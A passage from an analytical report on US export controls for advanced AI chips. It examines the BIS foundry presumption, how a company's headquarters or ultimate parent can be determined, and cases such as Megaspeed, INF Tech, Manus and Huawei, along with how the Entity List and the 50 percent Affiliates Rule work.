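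A company that can't buy Nvidia's chips can design its own and order them from a foundry, a plant that makes chips to other companies' designs. If the designer is openly Chinese, BIS can be very strict. According to Crowell & Moring, another law firm, BIS may presume that chips above the control thresholds were probably made in breach of US rules if their developer or producer has its headquarters or ultimate parent in a restricted country. The presumption affects anyone in the world who handles the chips, and the firm thinks it will be hard to rebut in practice.

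Customers that look harmless are a harder case for foundries, and BIS lists several ways they can mislead a foundry. The customer may lie about the chip's performance, and the contract may forbid the foundry to look at confidential design files. Or the customer may order a fairly modest chip and have a packaging company build it into something much more powerful. BIS had told foundries to be suspicious of designs with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory, but it later concluded that chips with fewer transistors could exceed the thresholds too.

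These problems led BIS to introduce the presumption about advanced logic chips in January 2025. A foundry could rebut it if one of these applied:

- BIS has put the designer on a list of approved designers.
- An approved packaging company vouches for the chip's transistor count.
- The designer is an "authorized" one, with its headquarters in Taiwan or certain allied countries, and with neither its location nor its ultimate parent's headquarters in Country Group D:5 or Macau. It must also give the foundry information about its business, which the foundry passes on to BIS.

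BIS planned to tighten the conditions for authorized designers after 13 April 2026. A designer would then have had to apply to join the approved list, and its authorized status would have expired 180 days later. BIS (2026) postponed the change a few days before the deadline.

The headquarters test is stricter for authorized designers than for buyers. A buyer passes if neither it nor its ultimate parent is headquartered in a restricted country. An authorized designer must also be headquartered in a favoured country. Singapore is not a favoured country, so a Singaporean designer with no Chinese connection has had to rely on BIS's list or an approved packaging company.

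The enforcement gap affected foundries too. BIS had announced it would not enforce the worldwide licence requirement, and if a controlled chip could go to a Singapore company without a licence, the foundry's duty to presume it was controlled hardly mattered. According to Tom's Hardware, former State Department official Chris McGuire complained that the May 2026 guidance left it unclear whether BIS was enforcing the foundry rule. He saw an opening for Chinese companies to buy manufacturing capacity from TSMC, although TSMC had reportedly sold out its most advanced production through 2028.

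After the November 2026 rule, designers that are neither approved nor authorized can rebut the presumption only in ways that depend on their location or their ultimate parent's headquarters, as Morrison Foerster explain. 이 (2026) reports in the South Korean trade paper ETNews (*美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려*) that the rule sharply cut back the route through approved packaging companies. The aim was to stop Chinese companies from getting advanced chips through shell companies in third countries. A shell company can misrepresent its ownership, so it makes sense to check the designer's location too. But the change also affects genuine designers in those countries, and 이 warns that Samsung's foundry business and Korean packaging firms could suffer.

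### Whom the test catches and misses

Suppose a Chinese clothing chain's branch in Milan wants a server with eight H100s to forecast demand. The supplier needs a licence and should expect a refusal, because the test applies to any quantity and any type of business. Yet the branch can rent the same computing power fairly easily, since the data-centre licence applies only above 12 million TPP, or about 95 such servers. The test also covers companies from countries other than China. At the end of 2023 Country Group D:5 included Lebanon, so a supplier selling the same server to a Lebanese bank's Paris branch would also have needed a licence and should have expected a refusal.

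If the test covered only AI companies and cloud providers, a Chinese cloud provider could buy its chips through a retailer in the same corporate group. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told BIS that Chinese-headquartered cloud providers outside China were the most worrying route to controlled chips. Export Compliance Daily reports that the center expected the headquarters test to be effective against them, though it called the approach novel and thought it might need adjusting. The risk of such workarounds is a good reason to cover large purchases by any Chinese group, but a much weaker reason to cover a single server in Milan.

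The test misses companies that can change or hide where they are based or who owns them. A Beijing start-up that moves its headquarters to Tokyo and sets up a Japanese company as its ultimate parent may escape it, even if all its engineers stay in Beijing. Resellers with no Chinese parent can also buy chips and pass them on, which is illegal but hard to spot from the buyer's corporate records. The US-China Business Council predicted that companies would spend heavily on checks that were unlikely to catch restricted buyers. This is probably too pessimistic about groups like Alibaba, whose headquarters is well known, but more convincing for small private companies, because a seller may have only the customer's word for who owns them.

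## Companies with founders, owners and engineers in several countries

BIS has not told sellers which facts determine where a company is headquartered, so even a seller who knows everything about a firm with founders, owners and engineers in several countries may be unable to say where its headquarters is.

### Facts that point to different countries

People who argue about a company's nationality usually cite its place of incorporation, its stock exchange listing, where its top managers work, its founders' citizenship, its investors, its engineers or where it keeps its data. All of these point to France for a bakery in Lyon, but for each technology company in this table they point to more than one country.

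| Company | Incorporated in | Run from | Founders | Owners | Engineers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Cayman Islands | Hangzhou | Mostly Chinese | Shareholders in New York and Hong Kong | Mostly in China |
| ByteDance | Cayman Islands | Beijing | Chinese | About 60 percent international investors, by its own account | Mostly in China |
| Zoom (video calls) | Delaware | San Jose, California | A US citizen born in China | Shareholders on Nasdaq | Several countries, with a large team in China |
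| INF Tech (AI models) | China | Shanghai | Reportedly a US citizen born in China | Private investors | Mostly in China |

The founder's citizenship is a particularly bad guide to a company's nationality. Zoom and INF Tech seem to have founders with similar backgrounds, but one company is run from California and the other from Shanghai. Judged by its owners' nationality, ByteDance would be mostly non-Chinese, though few people in Washington see it that way. Moving data has done little to settle the question either. TikTok put its American users' data on servers run by Oracle, a US company, but Congress still passed a law in 2024 to make ByteDance sell the app or face a ban.

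The most relevant facts for chip controls are probably who can decide where the chips go and what runs on them, and which government can pressure those people. That is a reason to give the most weight to where top management is located. But a government can also pressure engineers, or a founder whose family lives in its territory, and company registers don't record that.

### Offshore parents and control by contract

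Offshore holding companies are so common among Chinese technology groups because China limits foreign ownership of internet businesses, while many of its start-ups have needed foreign money. Sina, a Chinese web portal, found a way round this when it listed on Nasdaq in 2000. Lawyers call the arrangement a variable interest entity. In simplified form it looks like this:

```
Founders and foreign investors
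 |
 Cayman Islands parent (the company that lists abroad)
 |
 |-- 100%: Hong Kong company
           |
           |-- 100%: service company in China
                      :
                      :  contracts, no shares
                      :
                     Chinese operating company
                     (holds the licences; founders own the shares)
```

The operating company pays the service company fees that can absorb most of its profit. The operating company's shareholders, usually the founders, sign over their voting rights, pledge their shares as security and give the service company an option to buy those shares. Accounting rules then let the Cayman parent report the operating company's revenue as its own, although it owns none of the operating company's shares.

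Foreign investors in such a group may own most of it without controlling it. In 2011 Yahoo held about 43 percent of Alibaba and the Japanese company SoftBank about 30 percent, so judged by its shareholders, Alibaba was an American and Japanese company. But its founder, Jack Ma, had moved its payments business, Alipay, into a Chinese company that he controlled, arguing that Chinese licensing rules required it. Yahoo said it learned of the transfer only afterwards.

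The headquarters test works fairly well for ordinary structures of this kind. A seller that supplies chips to Alibaba's subsidiary in Singapore can trace the shares up to the Cayman parent, whose managers work in Hangzhou. The test works much less well when a Chinese group controls a foreign company by contract. Suppose a Singaporean owns all the shares of a data-centre company in Johor but has signed over the votes and profits to a group in Shenzhen. BIS has not said whether "ultimate parent" depends on share ownership or on control in the accounting sense, and the Johor company has a Chinese parent only under the second definition.

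### How courts and tax authorities find a company's real seat

Other branches of law have faced a similar question for more than a century. The best-known American answer is *Hertz Corp. v. Friend*, a 2010 Supreme Court case about whether a car-rental company could move a lawsuit from California state court to federal court. The Court held that a company's principal place of business is its "nerve center", the place where its top officers direct, control and coordinate its activities. This is normally the headquarters, and how much business the company does elsewhere doesn't matter. By that reasoning, a company run from San Jose is based there even if most of its engineers work in Shenzhen.

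The Court foresaw two difficulties that apply to chip buyers. If officers work in several places and coordinate over the internet, a judge should look for the place where the company's overall direction comes from. If a company sets up a sham headquarters, such as a mail drop or a bare office with a computer, the judge should look for the place where its officers actually run it.

Other tests give different results. For example, the start-up from the first section has its legal seat in Singapore and engineers in Shenzhen and London. Its chief executive might manage it from Shenzhen while its board meets in Singapore.

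| Test | What decides | Likely answer |
|---|---|---|
| Incorporation | Where the company is registered | Singapore |
| US nerve center | Where top officers direct the business | China |
| UK tax residence | Where the highest decisions are made, usually by the board | Singapore, if the board really decides |
| EU insolvency law | Where the company regularly manages its affairs, as outsiders can see | Singapore, unless outsiders can see that managers run it from elsewhere |
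| Chinese tax residence | Where the real management of business, staff, accounts and property takes place | China |

The nerve-center test fits the purpose of chip controls best. The Treasury Department already uses similar wording in its rules on American investment in Chinese technology companies, so BIS would not have to invent a definition. But the test would be harder for a server distributor to apply than for a judge or tax inspector, who can demand board minutes and emails. The distributor has to rely on a website, a company register and what the customer writes on a form.

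The EU test is more practical for sellers because it depends on what outsiders can see. It also discourages last-minute moves. The law presumes that a company's centre is at its registered office, unless the company moved the office in the three months before the insolvency case. BIS could similarly treat a company that leaves China as still headquartered there for a year or two. That would catch sham moves, but it would also penalise genuine ones during that period.

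### INF Tech and the chips in Jakarta

INF Tech is clearly based in Shanghai, where it develops AI models and its founder, Qi Yuan, also leads an AI institute at Fudan University. In November 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported how the company had gained access to about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which it could not have imported into China.

According to the report, Nvidia sold the chips to Aivres, a server maker in Silicon Valley. Aivres sold 32 server racks, each with 72 chips, to the Indonesian telecoms company Indosat for about $100 million. Indosat put them in a data centre in Jakarta for INF Tech to use. INF Tech said it did no military research and complied with US export rules. Renting chips to a Chinese company such as INF Tech was generally legal at the time, so nobody had to hide the customer's nationality.

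This is under-inclusion, and the November 2026 rule closes most of the gap. Each of these chips has a TPP of about 40,000, so the 2,304 chips have a combined TPP of roughly 92 million, more than seven times the level at which a data centre serving Chinese companies needs a licence. Stan reports that data centres already serving Chinese companies have 90 days from the start of the rule, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence.

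The ownership of Indosat, one of Indonesia's largest telecoms companies, is a harder problem. About half of the holding company that controlled Indosat belonged to Ooredoo, a Qatari telecoms group, and the rest to CK Hutchison, which has its headquarters in Hong Kong, which the EAR treat as part of China. If a company can have several ultimate parents, Indosat arguably had a Chinese one, and Aivres might have needed a licence to sell it any controlled chips, whoever Indosat's customers were. This argument rests only on the text of the rule, and nothing suggests that BIS has read it this way.

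### Megaspeed: Singaporean on paper

A seller would have found it much harder to classify Megaspeed, the Singapore cloud company suspected of passing Nvidia chips to Chinese firms. Liang (2026) sets out its history in *Megaspeed on US blacklist*. The company started in 2015 as 7Road International, an offshoot of a Chinese games business. In March 2023 it took its present name, and ownership passed to a company called Huang Le Limited, after the Chinese name of the executive Alice Huang. That November, ownership passed to Swiftdata, a newly formed Singapore company. The public register lists one Singaporean as the sole director of both Megaspeed and Swiftdata. When reporters visited Swiftdata's registered address in November 2026, they found an interior design firm.

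Megaspeed's assets grew from US$33 million in 2023 to US$3 billion in 2024, according to AsiaOne's *What we know about Megaspeed, Singapore-based customer of Nvidia* (2026). Liang cites a Bloomberg count of at least US$4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware imported through Megaspeed's affiliates by November 2025. That is well below the $7.5 billion of chips it allegedly passed to Chinese firms, so at least one of the figures is incomplete.

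The register did not reliably show who ran Megaspeed. It showed Alice Huang stepping down as managing director in November 2023. But US agents who inspected the company in June 2025 interviewed her as its chief executive, according to The Straits Times' *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026). Singapore's police later warned her for knowingly giving inaccurate information that played down her role. A seller who relied on the register in 2024 would have concluded that a Singaporean ran the company.

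Megaspeed's largest known financial link to China is through a customer, Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary Apex Enterprise Solutions. Apex paid Megaspeed and other companies about US$4.2 billion in advance to rent computing power in Southeast Asia, according to an unnamed source in AsiaOne's *What we know about Megaspeed, the Nvidia customer blacklisted by US* (2026). It took some of their assets as security, and Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary Speedmatrix reportedly pledged its whole business. The source said such prepayments are common in the industry, which is plausible because a data centre needs cash before it can buy servers.

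Apex would have needed a licence to buy the chips itself, because its ultimate parent has its headquarters in Hangzhou. But a customer that pays billions in advance and takes the provider's assets as security is in much the same position as a buyer. This kind of arrangement does not bring Megaspeed under the headquarters test or an ownership test, because neither test treats a lender as a parent company.

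Much of the rest is still allegation:

- BIS put Megaspeed, Swiftdata, Apex and four other companies on the Entity List on 23 November 2026. It cited a "significant risk" of diversion, and the listing rule does not say that a diversion took place, as Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) notes.
- The US Justice Department is leading a criminal investigation, but no charges against Megaspeed are known.
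- Singapore's police found insufficient evidence that Alice Huang had made false declarations about server purchases. Koh (2026), in *Alice Huang barred from re-entering Singapore after providing inaccurate information to police*, reports that the authorities cited the limited information they had received. They are still investigating Megaspeed and six other people.
- Alibaba calls the listing of Apex "erroneous" and denies diverting any restricted chips, according to Liang (2026), in *Alibaba disputes US blacklisting of Singapore subsidiary over chip rerouting risks*.
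- Megaspeed has hired an American law firm to lead a "comprehensive census" of its chips, CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026) reports.

The Singapore police investigated offences under Singapore law, so their finding doesn't clear anyone under US law. *Singapore’s Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (Singapore Ministry of Home Affairs, 2026) repeats that the country does not enforce other countries' unilateral export controls.

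If Megaspeed kept its chips in Southeast Asia and rented them to Alibaba, it probably did what the rules allowed, and the definition of "headquartered" was too narrow. If it sent them to China, that was already illegal, so the problem was enforcement and a broader definition would have added little. The public evidence for the rental relationship is much stronger than the evidence for smuggling.

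### Microsoft's engineers in China

Microsoft, by contrast, is headquartered in the United States under every version of the headquarters test, but it has run a research laboratory in Beijing since 1998. In 2024 its research and development group for Asia and the Pacific had about 7,000 engineers, most of them in China.

Under the location test, a supplier needs a licence to deliver H100s to Microsoft's Beijing laboratory. But Microsoft can let the laboratory's researchers use H100s in its data centres elsewhere. Their use doesn't count towards a data centre's limit for Chinese customers, as it would if they worked for a Chinese company in Beijing. Separate rules cover what technology Microsoft may release to individual engineers.

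Whether the rules are too narrow here depends on which risk BIS wants to reduce. Microsoft decides what its Beijing staff may run and can cut off their access immediately. It would also face prosecution in the US if it broke the rules, so it is a much safer holder of computing power than an unknown cloud company. But engineers take their experience with them when they leave. Wang Jian, who built up Alibaba's cloud business, had worked at Microsoft's Beijing laboratory.

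An American headquarters does not guarantee careful management either. In July 2025 ProPublica reported that Microsoft was using engineers in China to help maintain Defense Department cloud systems, under American supervisors who often lacked the skills to check their work. Microsoft then said it had stopped using China-based teams for those systems. The headquarters test seems sensible for Microsoft's chips, but it does very little about the knowledge staff take with them when they leave.

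### Manus and its sale to Meta

Butterfly Effect, the start-up behind Manus, is the clearest example of a company that tried to change its nationality. Manus is an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks such as web research without step-by-step instructions. The company was founded in 2022 and had offices in Beijing and Wuhan. It launched Manus in March 2025. That summer it rebranded as a Singapore company and laid off staff in China, according to *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026). Press reports at the time said it had about 120 employees in China, and that about 40 of them, all technical staff, moved to Singapore.

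Manus also had owners from more than one country. The American venture capital firm Benchmark had led a $75 million investment in the spring, and earlier backers included the Chinese group Tencent. Manus relied heavily on AI models that other companies had trained, including Claude, from the American company Anthropic, and versions of Alibaba's Qwen, so it had much less need to buy chips than a company like INF Tech.

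On 29 December 2025 Meta, the owner of Facebook, bought Manus for more than $2 billion. Telecompaper's *Manus to separate from Meta following China adjudication* puts the price at $2.5 billion. Meta said that no Chinese ownership would remain and that Manus would end its operations in China. By then the founders' citizenship and the origin of the technology were almost the only facts connecting the company to China.

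Those two were enough for Beijing to intervene. In January 2026 China's commerce ministry said it would examine whether the sale complied with Chinese rules on export controls, technology exports and overseas investment. The Financial Times reported in March that the authorities had barred two of the founders from leaving China. That spring Beijing blocked the deal on national security grounds. According to Telecompaper, the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, reportedly told Meta to reverse it.

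Meta complied, although the purchase had closed months earlier. According to Stan's *Meta cuts Manus off from data systems, begins unwinding deal* (2026), by June Meta had cut Manus off from its data systems and told staff to phase the product out, while the founders were seeking $1 billion to buy the company back. On 11 August Manus announced that it would become independent again. TechNode's *Manus resumes independent operations after Meta deal collapses* (2026) confirmed in September that it was operating under its original founders. Even the Chinese state newspaper China Daily called the reversal rare, in *Manus to continue independent operation after acquisition falls through* (2026).

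Under the US rules, Manus is a case of uncertainty. Its treatment would have changed several times in 18 months if it had wanted to buy H100s:

- Before the move, a seller would have needed a licence because the company was run from China.
- After the move, a seller could reasonably have treated it as Singaporean, though the founders' continuing ties to China might have made a cautious one hesitate.
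- As part of Meta, it had an American ultimate parent. If the sale had lasted, suppliers could have used the exemption in the five-country rule to ship chips to its Singapore office.
- Since the split, a supplier has again had to treat it as Singaporean at best, and chips for Singapore now need a licence.

If a Chinese group gained a controlling stake by funding the buyback, Manus would again have a Chinese ultimate parent, wherever its managers worked.

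### Chinese to Washington, a technology exporter to Beijing

The US headquarters test depends on where a company and its ultimate parent are based now, so a company can in principle escape it by moving. Chinese technology export rules depend instead on where the technology comes from. They cover transfers from China to other countries through trade, investment or cooperation, and an official catalogue lists technologies that need an export licence or can't be exported at all. A 2020 revision added systems that recommend content to individual users, which gave the Chinese government a say in any sale of TikTok. Reincorporating in Singapore therefore doesn't free a company from the Chinese restrictions, and moving its code and engineers there may itself need permission.

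Semafor, an American news site, reported in May 2025 that the US Treasury was asking about Benchmark's investment in Manus, under the rules that limit American funding of Chinese AI companies. This was only a reported inquiry, so it doesn't show that Washington had classed Manus as Chinese. But it shows why an American fund or buyer has to worry that Manus is too Chinese to invest in or take over.

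Beijing also has practical ways to enforce its view against a company that has left China. Founders may have relatives and property in China, and the authorities can stop them leaving if they visit. The company's buyer may also have business in China to lose. Meta earned about $18 billion from advertisers in China in 2024, many times what it paid for Manus. Meta could take the risk to that revenue into account even without an open threat from Beijing.

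So many companies move to Singapore to lower these risks that the practice has a nickname, "Singapore-washing". The term is unfair to companies that move their managers and staff there, but foreign sellers have trouble telling them apart from those that only rent an office and appoint a local director. Megaspeed has probably made sellers more suspicious of both.

### How companies have responded, and what it costs

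Some companies have moved employees out of China. In 2024 Microsoft asked about 700 to 800 employees there, mostly engineers working on cloud computing and AI, to consider transferring to countries such as the United States, Ireland or Australia. Relocation keeps a team's knowledge inside the company, but employees with families or elderly parents may refuse, and those who stay behind can join a Chinese competitor. Other companies have closed offices. IBM shut its main research and development operations in China in 2024, affecting more than 1,000 employees, and Amazon closed its AI laboratory in Shanghai a year later. Export rules were only one of several possible reasons for these closures. IBM's Chinese business, for example, had been shrinking for years.

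Buying out Chinese investors is another option. HeyGen, which makes AI-generated video, started in Shenzhen and moved to Los Angeles. It closed its Chinese company and reportedly asked its Chinese backers to sell their shares to American investors. A buyout removes doubts about whether a company has a Chinese parent, but investors who know the company needs them to leave can hold out for a better price. The money is also wasted if the rules depend on where the managers work.

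Most of Manus's Chinese workforce lost their jobs because of the move, which didn't secure the sale. The company also told some users that it would delete everything they had created since the day Meta bought it, and gave them until 23 August to save copies. *Manus splits from Meta after China orders reversal of $2bn deal* (2026) reports that the company attributed this to "regulatory requirements in specific parts of the world" without naming the requirements.

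The November 2026 rule has reduced the benefit of moving to Singapore much more for companies that want to buy chips than for those that rent computing power. A start-up that genuinely moves its headquarters there from Beijing, and has no Chinese parent, no longer counts towards a data centre's limit for Chinese customers, so it can rent as much computing power as it can afford.

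## Coverage by name and by ownership share

With a named list, BIS decides which companies to restrict, and the seller only has to look the customer up. For example, a seller doesn't need to work out whether Megaspeed is really Singaporean, because it has been on the Entity List since 23 November 2026. But a list covers only the companies BIS has found so far, and a listed company can register a new subsidiary in days. The Affiliates Rule was meant to fix this by covering subsidiaries automatically, but BIS suspended it after six weeks.

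### How a company gets onto the Entity List

BIS first published the Entity List in February 1997, to warn exporters about parties that might divert goods to programmes for weapons of mass destruction. It later widened the grounds for listing to cover activities contrary to US national security or foreign policy. By September 2025 the list had 3,396 parties, according to Kharon (2025), a company that sells data for checking customers.

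According to BIS's *Expansion of End-User Controls to Cover Affiliates of Certain Listed Entities* (2025), a committee of officials from the Commerce, Defense, Energy and State Departments and, where appropriate, the Treasury can add a company to the Entity List by majority vote. The committee needs "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts" that the company has acted against US interests or poses a significant risk of doing so. This is a fairly low standard, since the company need not have broken any export rule and BIS doesn't have to hear its side first.

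Each entry on the list states which goods need a licence. For many companies, that is everything subject to the EAR, which can include ordinary office computers, and BIS most commonly reviews applications with a presumption of denial. A listing can therefore be much harsher than the chip rules, but it is narrower than a full ban on doing business. BIS's *Entity List FAQs* (2016, updated November 2025) confirm that Americans can still buy from a listed company.

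BIS also lists some addresses because it thinks buyers there are likely to divert goods. A seller needs a licence to supply any company at a listed address, even an honest start-up that rents a room there.

### Getting off the list

A company that wants to leave the list writes to the committee in English, with supporting documents. The committee has 30 days to review the request, starting after BIS finishes its own review. The company stays on the list in the meantime, and the committee's decision is final.

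Removing a company from the list takes a unanimous vote, so a single department can keep it there. The rule is reasonable in part because BIS can't easily recover goods shipped after a mistaken removal, but it also means a mistaken listing can last a long time.

A well-connected company can probably get relief from a listing sooner than a small trading firm in Shenzhen could. In October 2025 BIS listed Chinese subsidiaries of Arrow Electronics, a large American distributor of electronic parts, over components found in drones used by Iranian-backed groups. According to Caixin's *美国暂停50%股权穿透监管规则一年 一家中国实体移出“实体清单”* (2025), BIS let Arrow resume normal business ten days after the company took action.

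### Why new subsidiaries escape

While the Affiliates Rule is suspended, a listing doesn't cover a company's separately incorporated subsidiaries, parents or sister companies. A seller still breaks the law by knowingly supplying a front for the listed company. But if a subsidiary has a new name and a plausible business, a search of the list won't turn up anything suspicious.

Matthew Axelrod, who used to run export enforcement at BIS, told a Kharon webinar that the agency was frustrated by how easily companies could set up such subsidiaries. Shanghai Suochen, a listed Chinese maker of engineering software, is one example. Kharon found several unlisted companies further down its ownership chain that had done business with the Chinese military for years, and a few other subsidiaries in Western countries.

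For AI chips, the headquarters test closes much of this gap, because it covers a listed Chinese company's subsidiaries whether or not BIS has named them. The gap matters more for goods that the chip rules don't cover, and for listed companies with no recorded Chinese parent. If Swiftdata, Megaspeed's listed Singaporean owner, set up a new Singapore company to buy chips for a data centre in Japan, the new company would not be on any list, and its registered headquarters and parent would both be in Singapore. The seller would need a licence only if it knew, or had good reason to suspect, what was going on.

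BIS has also given two different answers on whether a listing covers a company's branches, which are part of the company rather than separate firms. In the Affiliates Rule, BIS described a listed Chinese company's sales office in Malaysia as previously outside the restrictions, unless BIS had listed the office too or the seller had information that the goods were for the listed company. But the FAQs that BIS reissued when it suspended the rule say that a listing covers branches and applies to the listed entity wherever it is located, so a cautious seller will treat the Malaysian office as covered.

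### Huawei and the standards bodies

BIS listed Huawei, which makes telecoms equipment and chips, in May 2019. By August it had also named 114 of Huawei's affiliates outside the United States, from Argentina to Vietnam. But in the summer of 2025 Huawei still had 131 majority-owned subsidiaries the restrictions didn't cover, Berman and Chen reported in The Wire China, using data from the research company WireScreen.

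The listing also caused trouble for American companies that weren't trying to sell Huawei anything. Phones and networks from different makers work together because rival companies agree on technical standards, and Huawei is one of the biggest participants in the bodies that write them. An American engineer who explains a proposal at a meeting with someone from Huawei present may be releasing technology to Huawei, which could need a licence.

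BIS took five years to sort this out:

- In May 2019 it issued a temporary licence that allowed some work with Huawei on standards for 5G mobile networks.
- In August 2019 it published an advisory opinion on when the EAR's exemption for published information applied to standards work.
- In June 2020 it withdrew the opinion and rewrote the 93 entries for Huawei and its affiliates. Companies could now release less sensitive technology to them without a licence in order to develop a standard.
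- In September 2022 it extended the permission to every company on the list and to some software, as Duffy, in *US Commerce Department Authorizes Release of Certain Technology and Software*, explains.
- In July 2024 it took certain technology and software released for standards work out of the EAR altogether, according to *Commerce Department Removes Key Export Control Barriers for U.S. Industry Participants*.

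Reuters reported in May 2020 that some American engineers had stopped working with Huawei on standards, which industry and government officials thought had strengthened Huawei's voice. In *Release of “Technology” to Certain Entities on the Entity List* (2020), BIS acknowledged that it kept receiving questions. Baker McKenzie notes that comments on this corrective rule still showed "lingering uncertainty". In *Standards-Related Activities and the Export Administration Regulations* (2024), BIS wrote that it wanted to keep export controls and "associated compliance concerns" from getting in the way of American participation.

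Companies knew that the listing covered Huawei, but they were unsure what they could do in standards bodies where Huawei took part. The listing predictably reduced sales for Huawei's American suppliers. It also weakened American influence in standards bodies, the opposite of what the US government wanted.

### Xiaomi, Luokung and mistakes in naming companies

It is hard to tell how often BIS lists the wrong company, because it publishes only brief reasons and courts rarely examine them. A Defense Department list offers better evidence. In January 2021 the department named the phone maker Xiaomi and Luokung, a Beijing mapping-data company listed on Nasdaq, as "Communist Chinese military companies". The designation barred Americans from investing in them but did not restrict exports.

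Both companies sued in federal court in Washington. The department's case against Xiaomi relied mainly on the company's investments in 5G and AI and on a Chinese state award for entrepreneurs that its founder, Lei Jun, had received. Judge Rudolph Contreras observed that about 500 people had won the award since 2004, including leaders of an infant formula company. He blocked the designation in March 2021 because he found that the department probably lacked enough evidence that Xiaomi was tied to the Chinese military. In May, he blocked Luokung's designation, and the department agreed to drop Xiaomi's.

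These two cases show that an agency can name a large company on thin evidence. They don't show how often this happens, because companies with a good case are more likely to sue and the department made both designations in the last days of an administration. In 2025, however, another judge upheld the department's decisions to put the drone maker DJI and Hesai, which makes laser sensors for cars, on the list that replaced the old one.

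A company on the Entity List would find it harder than Xiaomi did to challenge its listing in court. Xiaomi sued under the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets courts overturn poorly reasoned agency decisions, but the export control statute exempts BIS from most of that act. A judge might therefore never review an Entity List designation, even if the evidence for it were as weak as the Defense Department's evidence against Xiaomi.

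### What the Affiliates Rule covers

BIS announced the Affiliates Rule on 29 September 2025, effective the same day. It covers any foreign company if listed parties own 50 percent or more of it. Listed parties are those on the Entity List, those on a separate list of military end users, and some of those under Treasury sanctions. BIS copied the threshold from the Treasury, which has long applied sanctions to companies that sanctioned parties own at least half of, so many exporters already had some experience with it.

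BIS adds together the stakes of different listed parties. In its example, one listed company owns 35 percent of a firm and another owns 15 percent, so together they reach the 50 percent threshold. The firm faces the strictest terms that apply to any of its listed owners. If sellers need a licence for everything they ship to the 35 percent owner, but only for certain goods they ship to the 15 percent owner, they need one for everything they ship to the firm. The result is the same if the owners swap stakes, so an owner with 1 percent could set the terms for a firm in which a less restricted listed company holds 49 percent.

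BIS adds together the stakes of owners on different lists. Davis Polk's *BIS adopts 50% rule* (2025) gives the example of a firm that is 30 percent owned by a company on the Entity List and 20 percent by one on the military list. Together, the two stakes reach the 50 percent threshold. The Treasury's rule doesn't always combine owners under different sanctions, so a company that passes a Treasury check could still fail the BIS one.

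The Affiliates Rule covers companies that listed parties own at least half of. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Adds New FAQs to Clarify Affiliates Rule* confirms that it does not cover a company that they control but own less than half of. This makes the test easier to apply than the headquarters test. A Chinese retailer and a Dutch group each own half of the Valencia data-centre company, so its status under the headquarters test is unclear. If the retailer were on the Entity List, the Affiliates Rule would cover the company, whoever had the casting vote. The rule would not cover a Johor data centre that a listed group controlled purely by contract.

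A listing covers a company's subsidiaries but not its parent, as Kharon explains. BIS has listed Apex, Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary, but that would not restrict Alibaba itself, even with the Affiliates Rule in force. The rule also exempts companies in the United States. Aivres, the Silicon Valley firm that supplied the servers for INF Tech's data centre in Jakarta, was reportedly about one-third owned by Inspur, a listed Chinese server maker. That share would have been too small for the rule to cover Aivres, and as an American company it would have been exempt even if Inspur had owned all of it.

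The rules cover a listed company's branches in any country, such as a sales office in Malaysia. ArentFox Schiff's lawyers found this stated only in BIS's explanatory material, and asked readers to point out any passage in the regulation that says it.

### Two ownership chains

Indirect stakes can produce odd results, because the rule looks at each company in the chain separately and doesn't multiply the percentages. Suppose a listed company owns half of a holding company, which owns half of a data-centre firm in Penang:

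```
Listed company
 |
 |-- 50%: Holding company            <- COVERED
           |
           |-- 50%: Penang Cloud     <- COVERED

Listed company's economic share of Penang Cloud:
50% × 50% = 25%
```

The holding company reaches the threshold, so the rule treats it as if it were listed. Because the holding company has a 50 percent stake in Penang Cloud, the rule also covers Penang Cloud, although the listed company is entitled to only a quarter of the profits.

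Now suppose the listed company cuts its stake in the holding company by one percentage point and buys a large direct stake in Penang Cloud:

```
Listed company
 |
 |-- 49%: Holding company            <- not covered
 |         |
 |         |-- 60%: Penang Cloud
 |
 |-- 40%: Penang Cloud               <- probably not covered

Listed company's economic share of Penang Cloud:
49% × 60% + 40% = 69.4%
```

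At 49 percent, the holding company falls below the threshold, so its stake in Penang Cloud doesn't count and only the direct 40 percent remains. Davis Polk points out that the Treasury would not treat such a company as blocked. The law firm expects BIS to reach the same result, though BIS hasn't explicitly adopted that part of the Treasury's guidance.

The listed company is entitled to nearly 70 percent of the profits in the case the rule probably doesn't cover, but only 25 percent in the case it does. Multiplying the percentages would avoid this, but sellers would need exact figures for every company in the chain. BIS's method lets them stop tracing a branch once they find that listed parties hold less than half of a company in it. However, a listed company can arrange its stakes to stay below that threshold.

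### Minority stakes and unknown owners

BIS treats a "significant" minority holding by a listed party, or shared board members, as a warning sign that calls for more checks. It has not said what percentage counts as "significant". A Singapore start-up with one listed Chinese investor holding 10 percent could lawfully buy American goods that need no licence for other reasons, but its suppliers would have reason to ask whether the goods might end up with that investor.

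An unknown ownership share can be worse for the buyer than a known minority stake. If a seller knows that a listed party owns part of a customer but can't find out how much, the seller must get a licence or find a licence exception that applies. A firm that is 5 percent owned by the listed party but can't prove it can therefore face the same restrictions as one that is 80 percent owned. This is a problem for private companies in countries where ownership records are closed.

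The Affiliates Rule also puts more risk on sellers than the headquarters test does. A seller violates the headquarters test only if it knew, or had good reason to know, who the customer was. Under the Affiliates Rule, it is liable even if it did not know that a listed company owned the customer, though its knowledge affects the size of the penalty. Checking ownership is expensive, and ArentFox Schiff's lawyers still didn't know how much checking BIS expected when a customer did not look suspicious.

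BIS issued a temporary licence meant to give some companies about 60 days to adjust. It allowed shipments to allied countries, and shipments almost anywhere to joint ventures with American or allied companies. BIS gave two expiry dates, 28 November and 1 December, but the licence ended on 10 November, when BIS suspended the whole rule. A covered company could also ask the committee for an exclusion by showing that it posed no significant risk of diverting goods to its listed owner. An exclusion requires amending the owner's entry, which takes a unanimous vote.

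### How many companies it would add

The estimates come from companies that sell ownership data and so benefit from a rule that makes people need it:

- WireScreen (2025) counted more than 20,000 Chinese entities, compared with roughly 1,300 China-related parties already on the Entity List.
- Sayari's *BIS50 Report* (2025) puts the worldwide number at tens of thousands.
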